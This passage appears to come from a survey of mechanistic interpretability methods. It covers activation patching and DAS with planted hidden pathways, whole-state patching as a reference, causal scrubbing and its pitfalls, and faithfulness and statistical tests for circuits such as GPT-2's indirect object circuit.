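The distance between a patched activation and normal ones is a poor guide for detecting such effects, because later layers respond to some directions and ignore others. Setting h₁ to 1,000 takes the small network far from any normal state but does not change the output. Raising h₂ from 0 to 2 is a much smaller step, yet it changes the output from 1 to 5.

Grant and colleagues call a departure from the normal distribution harmless if it does not affect the later computation, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or causes changes in behaviour that the test does not detect. They stress that whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim being tested. Changing h₁ is harmless for a claim about the output but not for a claim about what h₁ itself represents. As a partial remedy, they add a penalty for unnatural activations to the DAS training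 loss. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this brought patched activations closer to normal ones without making the patches less accurate.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested distance measures directly by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained models. The pathways stay silent on every prompt in the test set, but can fire when a patch pushes later activations outside their normal range. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to see which successful patches had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at detecting these patches, where random guessing scores 0.5. Patches that relied on a planted pathway therefore tended to look more natural than the others.

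Training made the problem worse when Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with planted pathways that visibly affected individual neurons. Those pathways supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task. In GPT-2 small, penalizing unnatural activations in later layers reduced that share from nearly all to less than 5%.

Liu and Chen propose a different test that reruns the patched model while keeping each later neuron within the range it shows in normal runs with the same answer. If the effect disappears, it depended on abnormal activity. The test worked well when a planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was abnormal.

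In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches failed this test. When the team trained DAS on Qwen2.5-7B while excluding the directions most likely to carry the real signal, about 30% of its remaining successes on subject-verb agreement at the final token depended on abnormal activity. Hidden pathways of this kind may therefore be uncommon in practice, at least when researchers don't exclude the real signal from the search. The low rates are weaker evidence about the MLP direction in GPT-2 small, which might pass the test by sending later heads a familiar signal from an unusual source.

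### When a part does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare each learned patch with whole-state patching rather than trying to judge whether an activation is natural. Whole-state patching copies everything at the same location from the source run. In published results on CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in language models, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching, although it copies only one direction of the same state. The comparison helps explain this odd result.

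Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that if we split a state into parts at right angles to each other and patch each part separately, the effects add up to the effect of patching the whole state. This holds to first order, which means treating the output as changing in proportion to the activations. In the small network it holds exactly. Copying the whole state from x = 5 into x = 1 raises the output by 4. Patching along h₃ or along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises it by 4 each time, and patching along the remaining direction, (1, −1, 0)/√2, lowers it by 4.

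Patching a part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if the other parts together push the output back. This does not require a separate mechanism that opposes the answer. The patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises h₂ by 2, and the patch along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 2, back to the 0 that the network would have produced by itself.

To see how large the excess can be, let Δ be the change in the activations between the two runs, and let w record how strongly the output responds to each activation. The effect of patching along a direction d of length 1 is

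effect(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

The first factor measures how strongly the output responds to changes along d, and the second measures how much the state differs along d between the runs. Their product is largest when d lies halfway between w and Δ. If the angle θ between w and Δ is less than 90°, the largest effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of patching the whole state. In the small network θ is about 72°, so patching along the best direction has 2.08 times the effect of patching the whole state. Patching along this direction from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of about 9.3.

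### What the training objective selects

DAS usually trains its direction with cross-entropy loss, which rewards a higher probability for the answer that the algorithm predicts, even after the patched model has become as confident as it was on the source input. Training therefore favours directions somewhere between Δ and w, whether or not they represent the variable better.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models by changing only the loss. They began with the last state before the output, where patching the whole state must reproduce the source run's output exactly because the output depends on nothing else. With cross-entropy, the learned direction changed the output by a median of 1.64 to 3.00 times as much as replacing the whole input did, depending on the model. When they started from the same directions but used a squared error with the effect of replacing the input as its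 target, the learned effect was typically within about 3% of that target. The size of the learned effect therefore came largely from the loss.

The angle between w and Δ explains why the effect of a patch could so greatly exceed that of patching the whole state. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, at which the formula allows an effect about 3.3 times as large. Researchers can measure this angle before they train anything.

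The pattern was similar earlier in the network. In six small models, the team examined 18,221 locations that the change of input reaches, and DAS with cross-entropy produced a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. DAS with squared error also overshot when its target was the effect of replacing the whole input, because a single location normally produces only part of that effect. It came close to the whole-state effect at the same location when that was the target.

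Much of the excess at these earlier locations comes from attention. In one prompt, the model had to complete the verdict of a review that began "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". The source versions replaced both emotional words with negative ones. In a small Qwen model, patching the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 produced about a tenth of the full effect, while patching along the learned direction produced 86% of it. When the team held all later attention weights at their original values, the learned direction's effect also fell to about a tenth. The patch had worked mainly by making the last word attend more to "cherished".

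### Whole-state patching as a reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a check for anyone who reports a learned effect. The researcher patches the whole state at the same location, both alone and together with one other region of the sentence in the same layer, and takes as the reference whichever setting had the larger effect on the training examples. The researcher then reports the ratio of the learned effect to the reference effect, and does not count a ratio above one as stronger evidence about the location. If the reference effect is not clearly above zero, the learned effect is no evidence that the network uses the location. In every case, the researcher also repeats the learned patch with attention held fixed. The check requires no further training and uses at most five patched runs per pair of inputs.

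The table gives some of their results as multiples of the effect of replacing the whole input.

| Location | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction, attention held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Last state before the output | 1.00 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "very" in another prompt, layer 12 | About 0 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

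At "sweet", the network itself produces about as much of the effect as the learned direction does, whereas at "very", the learned direction changes the answer even though the whole state has no clear effect. The team found 4,300 locations like "very", but most of the learned effects there were small, with a median of 0.04.

Whole-state patching is a sensible reference because it involves no training that could optimize for a large effect, and it copies a state that the network produced at that location. But comparing a direction with this reference tests only the size of its effect, and a wrong direction can have an effect of the right size. In the small network, patching the diagonal direction changes the output exactly as much as patching the whole state, so the direction would pass. If a direction has a larger effect than the whole state, that is a reason to discount the extra effect,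 but not to reject the direction. Patching Makelov and colleagues' direction in the residual stream has a larger effect than patching the whole state (140.7% versus 123.6%), although their other experiments suggest that the model uses that direction.

The reference also helps little when a hypothesis concerns one of several variables at the same location. Mueller and colleagues wanted to swap only the carried 1 between two sums. Copying the whole state could copy the other digits too, so a poor result would not be evidence against the hypothesis about the carry.

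A small patching effect can also mislead, because another component may carry the same information and be sufficient by itself. Patching two regions at once catches some of these cases, but not those involving three or more.

The patched network as a whole is also not in a natural state, since the state at one location comes from a different run than the rest. In one Pythia model, copying the states at the adjective and the verb changed the output about 20% more than replacing the entire input did.

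Finally, two real signals at one location might cancel, and then the whole state would have no effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that the rest of the network receives only the net effect. This answers how much the location contributes, but a hypothesis about the steps inside it would still need a separate test.

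## Causal scrubbing

Patching experiments usually change one part of a network and check whether the answer changes as predicted. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a way to test a whole hypothesis at once, using changes that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. The method replaces activations with others that, according to the hypothesis, carry the same information. It makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows in a single run and measures how much the network's performance drops.

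A researcher using causal scrubbing draws two graphs. One shows the network, with a node for each computation and arrows for the results that pass between nodes. The other, the interpretation graph, has a node for each step of the proposed algorithm. The researcher then pairs every node of the interpretation with a node of the network. Network nodes without a partner count as unimportant, meaning that the behaviour does not depend on any information they carry about the current input.

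### A run by hand

The team's introductory example is a network that should answer "true" if x₁ > 3 or x₂ > 3. Each input consists of three numbers and a label giving the correct answer, such as (5, 6, 7, true). This version is simple enough to scrub by hand:

A = max(0, x₁ − 3)
B = max(0, x₂ − 3)
C = 0.01x₃
D = A + B + C

The network answers "true" if D is above 0.5. The hypothesis is that A represents whether x₁ > 3, B represents whether x₂ > 3, and D represents whether at least one of these is true, while C is unimportant. Suppose the dataset has six inputs:

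| Input | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | true |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 4 | true |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 1 | true |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 2 | true |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 8 | false |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 | false |

Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output. We pick a reference input, say input 1, and keep its label as the correct answer.

1. On input 1, at least one of x₁ and x₂ is above 3. The same is true of inputs 1 to 4, so the hypothesis lets us take D from any of them. We pick input 2 at random.
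2. A must now agree with input 2, where x₁ is above 3. Inputs 1, 2 and 3 qualify. We pick input 3, which gives A = 3.
3. B must also agree with input 2, where x₂ is not above 3. Inputs 2, 5 and 6 qualify. We pick input 5, which gives B = 0.
4. C is unimportant, so any input will do. We pick input 6, which gives C = 0.05.
5. The network computes D = 3 + 0 + 0.05 = 3.05 and answers "true", which matches the label of input 1.

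We then repeat this with other reference inputs and other random choices, and average the results. In a deeper network, the procedure continues back through every layer to the input. For example, if A also received x₂ and x₃, we would take those two numbers from a random input, because under the hypothesis only x₁ matters to A.

Every possible run gives the correct answer here. Suppose we claim instead that the network checks only x₁, which makes B as unimportant as C. On inputs 1, 2 and 3, A stays above 0 and the answer is always correct. On inputs 4, 5 and 6, A is 0 and B comes from a random input. Half of the inputs have x₂ above 3, so the answer is correct only half the time. Overall accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, which counts against the claim.

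When one component feeds several others, causal scrubbing gives each path to the output its own copy of the component, and each copy can receive a different replacement. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) point out in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* that causal scrubbing can therefore mix more inputs than ordinary patching. The extra mixing makes the test stricter in that respect, but the number of copies can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

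### Why the replacements come from other inputs

Redwood Research takes the claim that a component is unimportant to mean that nothing relevant depends on how the component varies between inputs. Researchers who make this claim seldom mean that the component could be changed in any way without consequences. For example, C never affects the answer at its normal values, but setting it to 1,000 would make the network answer "true" to everything. Resampling tests the claim directly, because it keeps the component's usual range of values and breaks only their connection with the current input.

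Zero and mean ablation test how a slightly different network would behave, so they can make a component look more or less useful than it is. Suppose a model's estimates of some quantity happen to rise when an irrelevant component is fixed at its average, a value it never normally takes. Mean ablation then makes the component look useful on data where the model already guesses too high, and harmful where it guesses too low.

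Ablation with a constant can also hide a component that the model uses. If training randomly switches components off, a model may learn to rely on a backup whenever one of them outputs zero. Zero ablation then activates the backup and makes the main component look useless. Resampling gives the model a normal signal with the wrong information, so performance falls.

As in other patching experiments, the replacement activations may still form a combination that no input produces. Under causal scrubbing, any resulting damage counts against the hypothesis, which should have specified that those activations have to agree.

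### The percentage of loss recovered

A network's loss measures how bad its answers are. To make the loss after scrubbing easier to interpret, the team places it on a scale between two reference points:

loss recovered = 100% × (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the untouched network, and L_shuffled is the loss after pairing its outputs with randomly chosen labels. If each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, L_model is 0 on the six inputs. Two thirds of both the answers and the labels are "true", so random pairs disagree 4/9 of the time, and L_shuffled is 4/9. The claim that the network checks only x₁ has a scrubbed loss of 1/4, which recovers 44% of the gap between L_shuffled and L_model.

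In the XOR network that adds its inputs, the false hypothesis that h₁ already holds XOR agrees with every ordinary activation, but it recovers only 37.5% of the loss if we treat h₂ as unimportant. The hypothesis that h₁ computes OR and h₂ computes AND recovers 100%.

The percentage can be below 0 or above 100. It exceeds 100% when the replacements remove something that was making the network's answers worse, and it is negative when they do more damage than shuffling the labels. Suppose a network answers "true" whenever two neurons agree. Each neuron is on half the time, the two agree on 90% of inputs, and the network is always right. Shuffling the labels would make it wrong on 18% of inputs. If a hypothesis allows us to replace the neurons' values independently, they agree only half the time, so the network is wrong on 50% of inputs and the score is −178%.

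### Balanced parentheses and repeated text

The team first tested a small transformer that it had trained to recognise balanced parentheses. A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing parentheses and, reading from left to right, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones. The transformer has three layers with two attention heads each, and it classified almost all the test strings correctly.

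The basic hypothesis was that three heads pass the important information directly to the output. In this hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 (named by layer and number, counting from 0) check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and begins with an opening one. Head 2.1 checks that the nesting is valid at every position. The team then hypothesized that heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from an earlier head, which computes the overall proportion of opening parentheses and writes it at the first parenthesis. They also hypothesized that head 2.1 gets its information separately from each position in the string.

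| What we test | Loss | Loss recovered | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Roles of the three heads | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Roles, and inputs to heads 1.0 and 2.0 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Roles, and inputs to head 2.1 | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Roles, and inputs to all three heads | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| Same guess for every string | 0.57 | 87% | 74% |

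The scores fall as the claims become more specific, which is expected because more specific claims allow more replacements. Redwood Research concluded that the hypotheses were reasonably accurate but omitted some pathways or slightly misidentified some features.

As the last row shows, a constant guess recovers more of the loss than the scrubbed network's 72%. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that ignored the string and always assigned a 26% chance of balance would recover 87%. The team later acknowledged that it should have reported this comparison. The scrubbed network still classifies more strings correctly than the constant guess does, but its loss is higher because it remains very confident when it is wrong.

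The second test concerned induction, a simple way to continue text by repeating an earlier sequence. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier and the text now reads "Harry", an induction head helps the model predict "Potter". The head forms a query at the current position, compares it with a key at each earlier position, and copies a value from the positions that match best. In the simplest account, the query is the current token, the key at each position is the token before it, and the value is the token at that position. The query "Harry" therefore matches the key at "Potter", and the head copies "Potter".

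The team tested this account on a transformer with two layers of attention and no MLPs, using web text where induction was likely to help. It recovered only 35% of the loss. The team then made three revisions:

- The head could compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.
- The query and value could also depend on what the first layer computed at the same position.
- Three first-layer heads that attend to repeats of the current token could contribute as if they attended only to the token itself.

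The revised hypothesis recovered 86%, but the team's detailed account, *Causal Scrubbing Results on Induction Heads*, describes the final hypotheses as neither fully specific nor fully understandable to people.

### Revising a hypothesis until its score rises

Redwood Research presents this kind of revision as a strength of the method, because a researcher can quickly see whether a change helps. But it is also how someone fits a curve, since the team saw a poor score, changed the hypothesis, and reported a better score on the same kind of text.

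Researchers can always raise the score by claiming less. This is a larger problem than fitting chance features of a small sample, because web text is plentiful. A hypothesis that everything in the network matters allows no replacements, so it recovers 100% of the loss and explains nothing. All three revisions to the induction hypothesis let more information reach the head, and so ruled out replacements that the first version had allowed. Some of the rise from 35% to 86% is therefore like the better fit of a curve with extra terms. The percentage of loss recovered includes no penalty like the one Akaike's rule applies to each extra parameter. The team considered limiting how far a hypothesis could restrict the replacements, but did not work out how.

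Some revisions also allow new substitutions, which could lower the score. Under an earlier version of the parenthesis hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 check only whether the counts of opening and closing parentheses are equal. That version recovered 88%, and adding that the heads check the first parenthesis raised this to 93%. After the change, strings like ")(()", which have equal counts but begin with a closing parenthesis, could no longer replace strings that pass the heads' check but could now replace strings that fail it.

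If the heads had ignored the first parenthesis, the new replacements would have made unbalanced strings look balanced. Instead, the loss on unbalanced strings fell from 0.25 to 0.18, and the loss on balanced strings halved. The team also had a reason for the revision before running this test, because one head tended to give evidence of imbalance when the first parenthesis was closed. The gain of five percentage points is therefore better evidence than the much larger gain on induction, although a test on fresh data would have strengthened both results.

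### False hypotheses that pass

Causal scrubbing tests only which inputs a hypothesis treats as equivalent, so a researcher doesn't have to say how activations encode a variable's values. There is no map to train, which removes one of the freedoms that make alignment maps unreliable. But a hypothesis can then pass by drawing too many distinctions. Suppose we claim that h₁ and h₂ in the XOR network each record the values of both A and B. This hypothesis treats no two inputs as equivalent, so we cannot replace any activation with one from a different input, and the score is 100%. Yet the claim is false, because h₁ is 1 on both 01 and 10 and so cannot record whether A or B was 1.

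Jenner and colleagues use hypotheses of this kind to show how the method differs from causal abstraction. The interchange interventions used in causal abstraction include swaps that should change the answer, whereas causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should preserve every value in the interpretation. A commenter asked the Redwood team whether causal scrubbing could also test changes that should alter the behaviour. One of the authors liked the idea but warned that such changes might take the network so far from its normal states that even a correct hypothesis would fail the test.

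Researchers regain much of the freedom to choose an encoding when they draw the network's graph. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer write-up of the work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues allow any graph that gives the same results as the original on the dataset. This lets researchers split an activation into one direction and a remainder, for example, but it also allows a lookup table of the network's outputs. Chan and colleagues call this freedom "one of the biggest theoretical problems with this approach". Researchers therefore have to justify the graph separately, because the score cannot show whether the graph represents the network's real computation.

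A node in a hypothesis can also correctly describe the output of part of a network without showing how that part computes it. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a network that compares 1/x₀ with 1/x₁. If both inputs are positive, a single node labelled "x₀ > x₁" passes causal scrubbing because it gives the same result. Dividing a node into smaller steps can expose some differences between the hypothesised and actual computations, but only if the researcher thinks to do this.

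The dataset limits the test in two ways. If two features always occur together, they divide the inputs into the same groups, so no replacement can show which one the network uses. If they almost always occur together, choosing the wrong one may barely change the result. The parenthesis hypothesis that left out the first parenthesis still recovered 88%, and the mistake could not be detected from that number. The dataset may also contain no suitable replacement, for example when the hypothesis requires another text with the same names at the same distant positions, or one in which a continuous quantity has exactly the same value. The original input is then the only choice, and that part of the hypothesis goes untested.

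Other false hypotheses pass because the replacements improve the network's performance. Models often have components that suppress a rule of thumb where it would fail. On inputs where the rule works, these inhibitory components only hurt performance. Suppose the rule adds 5 to the logit of the right answer and an inhibitory component subtracts 2. A hypothesis that leaves out the inhibitory component could also miss a part of the rule worth 2 logits, and the two omissions would cancel out.

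Replacements can also separate errors that normally reinforce each other. Suppose a network's output contains two error terms that are both 1 or both −1, with equal probability. Their sum is always 2 or −2, so the average squared error is 4. If a hypothesis allows the two terms to be drawn from different inputs, they cancel half the time and the average falls to 2. The hypothesis scores above 100% because it omits the connection between the errors.

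Similarly, in the parenthesis network, the score rose from 77% to 84% when the team drew different parts of head 2.1's input from different strings, although the hypothesis had become more specific. Mixing the strings had diluted misleading signs of imbalance. The team judged that the improvement did not support the hypothesis.

Scrubbing with a false hypothesis can even give a network information it lacks. The team imagined a model that must either guess a bit it cannot compute or decline to answer. In easy rounds, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model guesses in easy rounds and declines in hard ones, which earns 0.25 points per round on average. Under the false hypothesis that the model knows the answer in hard rounds, scrubbing replaces half of its refusals there with guesses from easy rounds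 that happen to be correct, which raises the average to about 2.6 points.

Averaging over inputs can also let a false hypothesis pass. Scheurer and colleagues describe a network that adds up a list of numbers but always overshoots by 2. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1. Under the false hypothesis that the network ignores this number, scrubbing replaces it with 1 or −1 at random. The error becomes 0 in a quarter of runs, 4 in another quarter, and stays at 2 in the rest. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

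Scheurer and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the loss on each input separately. The Redwood team had chosen averages because comparing individual outputs would require a hypothesis to explain every random quirk of the network, including those that don't affect its overall performance. A commenter on the pitfalls post replied that a component which makes no net difference on one dataset could be crucial on another. Averages suit a hypothesis about why the network performs well on a particular dataset, but they are a weak test of a hypothesis about how it produces each answer.

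### Letting an opponent add detail

Redwood Research does not expect any practical test to reject every false hypothesis. It compares hypotheses about networks to arguments that later arguments can overturn, a view it shares with work on heuristic explanations. As a remedy, it proposes letting an opponent add requirements about which activations must agree. The combined hypothesis allows a replacement only if the original and the addition both allow it. If an addition changes the score considerably, the original left out something important.

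For the two matching errors, the opponent would require both terms to come from the same input, which would return the score to 100%. In the guessing game, the opponent would forbid replacing a hard round with an easy one. For head 2.1, the opponent would require all parts of the input at each position to come from the same string, which would bring the score back to 77%. An opponent could also show that the hypothesis is missing an inhibitory component by adding that component to it.

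The remedy would not catch the hypothesis that everything matters, because nothing can be added to it. It also requires a way to combine hypotheses based on incompatible graphs of the network, and the team did not have one. A hypothesis that survives a skilled opponent may also be too complicated for anyone to understand.

### The authors' later doubts

A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, one of the authors, admitted in the comments to being confused about what the scores meant. Shlegeris's biggest regret about the research was having thought their meaning was clear. A score near 95% would suggest that an explanation was basically correct, but the scores the team obtained could mean either that an explanation was mostly right with a few gaps or that it was too incomplete to be useful.

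Shlegeris suggested using the percentage of loss recovered to search for explanations, but judging them by whether they help with a separate task, such as finding inputs that fool the model. Revising a hypothesis to improve its score would then also be less of a problem, because researchers would judge the revised hypothesis on the separate task.

Shlegeris later gave a harsher verdict in the same comments. He still considered the score the most reasonable available measure of how much an explanation covers, but he described the project's main contribution as the negative finding that induction heads were not the simple circuit many people described. While at Redwood, Variengien also applied causal scrubbing to the indirect object identification circuit, which he had helped discover, and Shlegeris called the results mediocre. Redwood stopped working on interpretability a few months after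 the project. Shlegeris came to believe that researchers had not produced very faithful explanations of any model larger than a toy, and would not be able to.

Shlegeris also thought that few researchers had adopted the method because it is awkward to implement and makes their explanations look bad. Another researcher replied by pointing to successful uses on small networks. An explanation of how one network does modular arithmetic had held up well, and two researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability challenges. Geiger and colleagues have since shown how to express causal scrubbing in terms of causal abstraction. *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, the documentation for a collection of interpretability tests, lists causal scrubbing alongside activation patching.

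The low scores only partly support Shlegeris's pessimism. They show that several appealing explanations were incomplete, but the team tried only a few, and better ones may be possible. The scores also don't settle how well researchers can do with less ambitious explanations. Thomas Kwa asked whether the pessimism extended to circuits that identify which parts of a model do a task but not what algorithm those parts run. Another commenter took Shlegeris to mean only explanations that people can fully understand, and thought the prospects for the circuits Kwa described would depend on the model and on how small the circuit had to be.

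## Faithfulness scores for circuits

Most circuit research makes a smaller claim than the hypotheses Redwood Research tested with causal scrubbing. A researcher who proposes a circuit claims that certain components produce a behaviour, and may leave open what each component computes. The usual test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The result is a faithfulness score:

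score = (m(circuit) − m(ablated)) / (m(network) − m(ablated))

Here m is the average of some measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference. We calculate it for the full network, for the circuit with everything else ablated, and for the network with everything ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated network. A score of 1, or 100%, means the circuit matches the full network on average.

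Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) apply this kind of score to subject-verb agreement in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They measure the probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs, and ablate with activations from a sentence that needs the opposite verb form. If this difference is 0.6 for "The book on the table" and −0.6 when every activation comes from "The books on the table", a circuit that reaches 0.3 scores (0.3 + 0.6)/(0.6 + 0.6) = 75%.

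A score above 100% means that the circuit shows the behaviour more strongly than the full network does, and a negative score means that the circuit does worse than no circuit at all. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports weak and negative scores for indirect object identification in GPT-2. One automatic method found a circuit that scored 0.07 on sentences about two people. Its circuit for sentences about three people scored −0.85 on sentences of that kind.

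### The indirect object circuit

The best-known circuit is the one Wang and colleagues proposed for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, sorted into seven groups. On "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit should work as follows:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Previous token heads and induction heads produce a similar signal by another route.
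2. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S is for "subject") pick up this signal and make three name mover heads attend less to "John".
3. The name movers attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Two negative name movers work against this by lowering the logit of the name they attend to. The team speculated that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. The last group is eight backup name movers, which take over the copying if someone ablates the name movers.

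With the other heads ablated, the circuit's average logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the network's 3.56. This percentage leaves out m(ablated), which should be close to zero here because the averages used for ablation contain no information about the names in the sentence.

A simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads came even closer, within 0.1 of the network's average. The team therefore added two further criteria, completeness and minimality. Let F(X) be the average logit difference when only the components in X are active, let C be the circuit and let M be the whole network. The circuit is complete if

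|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small for every set K of components in the circuit. In other words, the circuit and the network should still match after losing the same parts. In the earlier network with two sufficient pathways, A and B, a circuit containing only A is faithful but not complete, because the network still works after we remove A and the circuit does not.

The IOI circuit has about 67 million subsets of heads, so the team could test only some of them. When they removed random sets or whole groups of heads, the circuit's logit difference stayed close to the network's, whereas the simpler circuit failed these tests. They then built sets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the network's normal logit difference, and the simpler circuit did about as badly. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the team could not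 explain why removing them had such large effects.

A circuit is minimal if every component v in it matters after the removal of some set K, meaning that

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. This allows for redundancy. In the network with two pathways, removing A from the full circuit changes nothing, but removing it after B does. Every head in the IOI circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its normal value. That is a lenient standard, since the team could choose a different K for each head.

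### Averages that hide errors

A circuit can match a network on average while differing from it on every input. Suppose the logit differences on two inputs are as follows, and the fully ablated network gives 0 on both.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Circuit | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Circuit as a percentage of network | 25% | 250% | 137.5% |

If we average the logit differences before dividing, the score is 100%, although the circuit is off by 3 on each input. If we divide first and then average, the score is 137.5%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports the same discrepancy in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, and dividing first gave substantially higher scores. The percentages for single sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands. Miller and colleagues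 concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual sentences.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher reply that the extreme percentages mostly come from the formula. They found that scores tend to be worst where the network's behaviour is weak, which makes the formula divide by a small number. If the network's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the score is 10,000%, yet the error is only a third the size of either error in the table. This is a good reason to ignore the outliers, but not to excuse a circuit with large absolute errors. Reporting the average absolute error would reveal such a circuit. That average is 3 in the table and would be close to 0 for a faithful circuit.

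### Different ablations, different scores

The score also depends on how the researcher ablates the rest of the network. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. Some ablated whole components, so that everything downstream received the replacement, while others ablated individual connections, which changed the input to only one recipient. The studies also differed in what they replaced activations with and whether they did so at every token position. Some ran the model on an altered prompt and restored the circuit's normal activations instead of ablating everything else.

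These choices greatly affected the IOI circuit's score. Ablating connections instead of components raised it substantially. Miller and colleagues matched Wang and colleagues' claim most closely when they ablated connections and respected the token positions in the proposed circuit, and the median score was then well over 100%. Resampling gave lower scores than averages, and ablating at every position lowered the score again. Even using more sentences to compute the averages raised it.

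Makou and colleagues warn that ablating whole components can inflate a faithfulness score, because the components in the circuit can still use connections that the circuit leaves out. For the IOI circuit, however, ablating whole components gave a lower score than ablating individual connections, so researchers cannot assume that either procedure is always stricter.

Part of the problem is that the task a circuit must perform depends on the type of ablation. For example, Miller and colleagues examined a circuit that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Replacing all of the model's activations with averages gave about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Resampling them all gave 0%, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport and so supplied a wrong answer.

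The same issue affects benchmarks with known circuits. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know the algorithm in advance. One program computes, at each position in a string, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection in the compiled model carries only the position of each character to an attention head. This information is the same for every string, so resampling preserves it and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, which makes the connection essential.

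An earlier comparison of three automatic discovery methods had treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct, although the methods relied on resampling, and all three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adjusted two of the methods to work with connections and compared all three with the resampling circuit. All three recovered it perfectly. So even when researchers know the algorithm, they have to decide which parts of it count as the task before they can say which circuit is correct. For IOI, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if it only has to choose the right name.

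### Statistical tests of circuits

A score of 87% is also hard to interpret without knowing what a perfect circuit or a random one would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the network should each outperform the other on about half of all inputs. The team accepted anything from 40% to 60%.
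- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of the rest of the network on an input should be unrelated to the full network's performance on it.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should nearly always matter more than removing one from a random path that the team had added to it.

The team applied these tests to two Tracr circuits and four that researchers had found in trained models. In the docstring task, a model predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. In Greater-Than, GPT-2 small completes a range of years. If a war began in 1732, for example, the last two digits of its end year should be above 32.

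| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion of "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, reversing a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the IOI circuit, and about half from the Greater-Than circuit, without lowering either circuit's faithfulness. This is compatible with the minimality result of Wang and colleagues, who tested heads instead of connections and could remove other heads before testing each one.

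These circuits were still far better than chance. Both were more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits, even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model. For all four circuits from trained models, removing the circuit also did more damage than removing an equally large random set of connections from the rest of the network.

The passes are weaker evidence than the failures. A circuit passes a strict test unless the data show a clear violation, so a test on too few inputs could pass a bad circuit. The team did not measure how often this happens. The equivalence test also ignores the size of errors. If half the inputs were like input 1 in the earlier example and half were like input 2, the circuit would pass, because it would be below the network half the time and above it the other half.

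### Self-repair

Ablation can also mislead because of self-repair, in which later components make up for some of the loss when a researcher removes an earlier one. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads had taken over.

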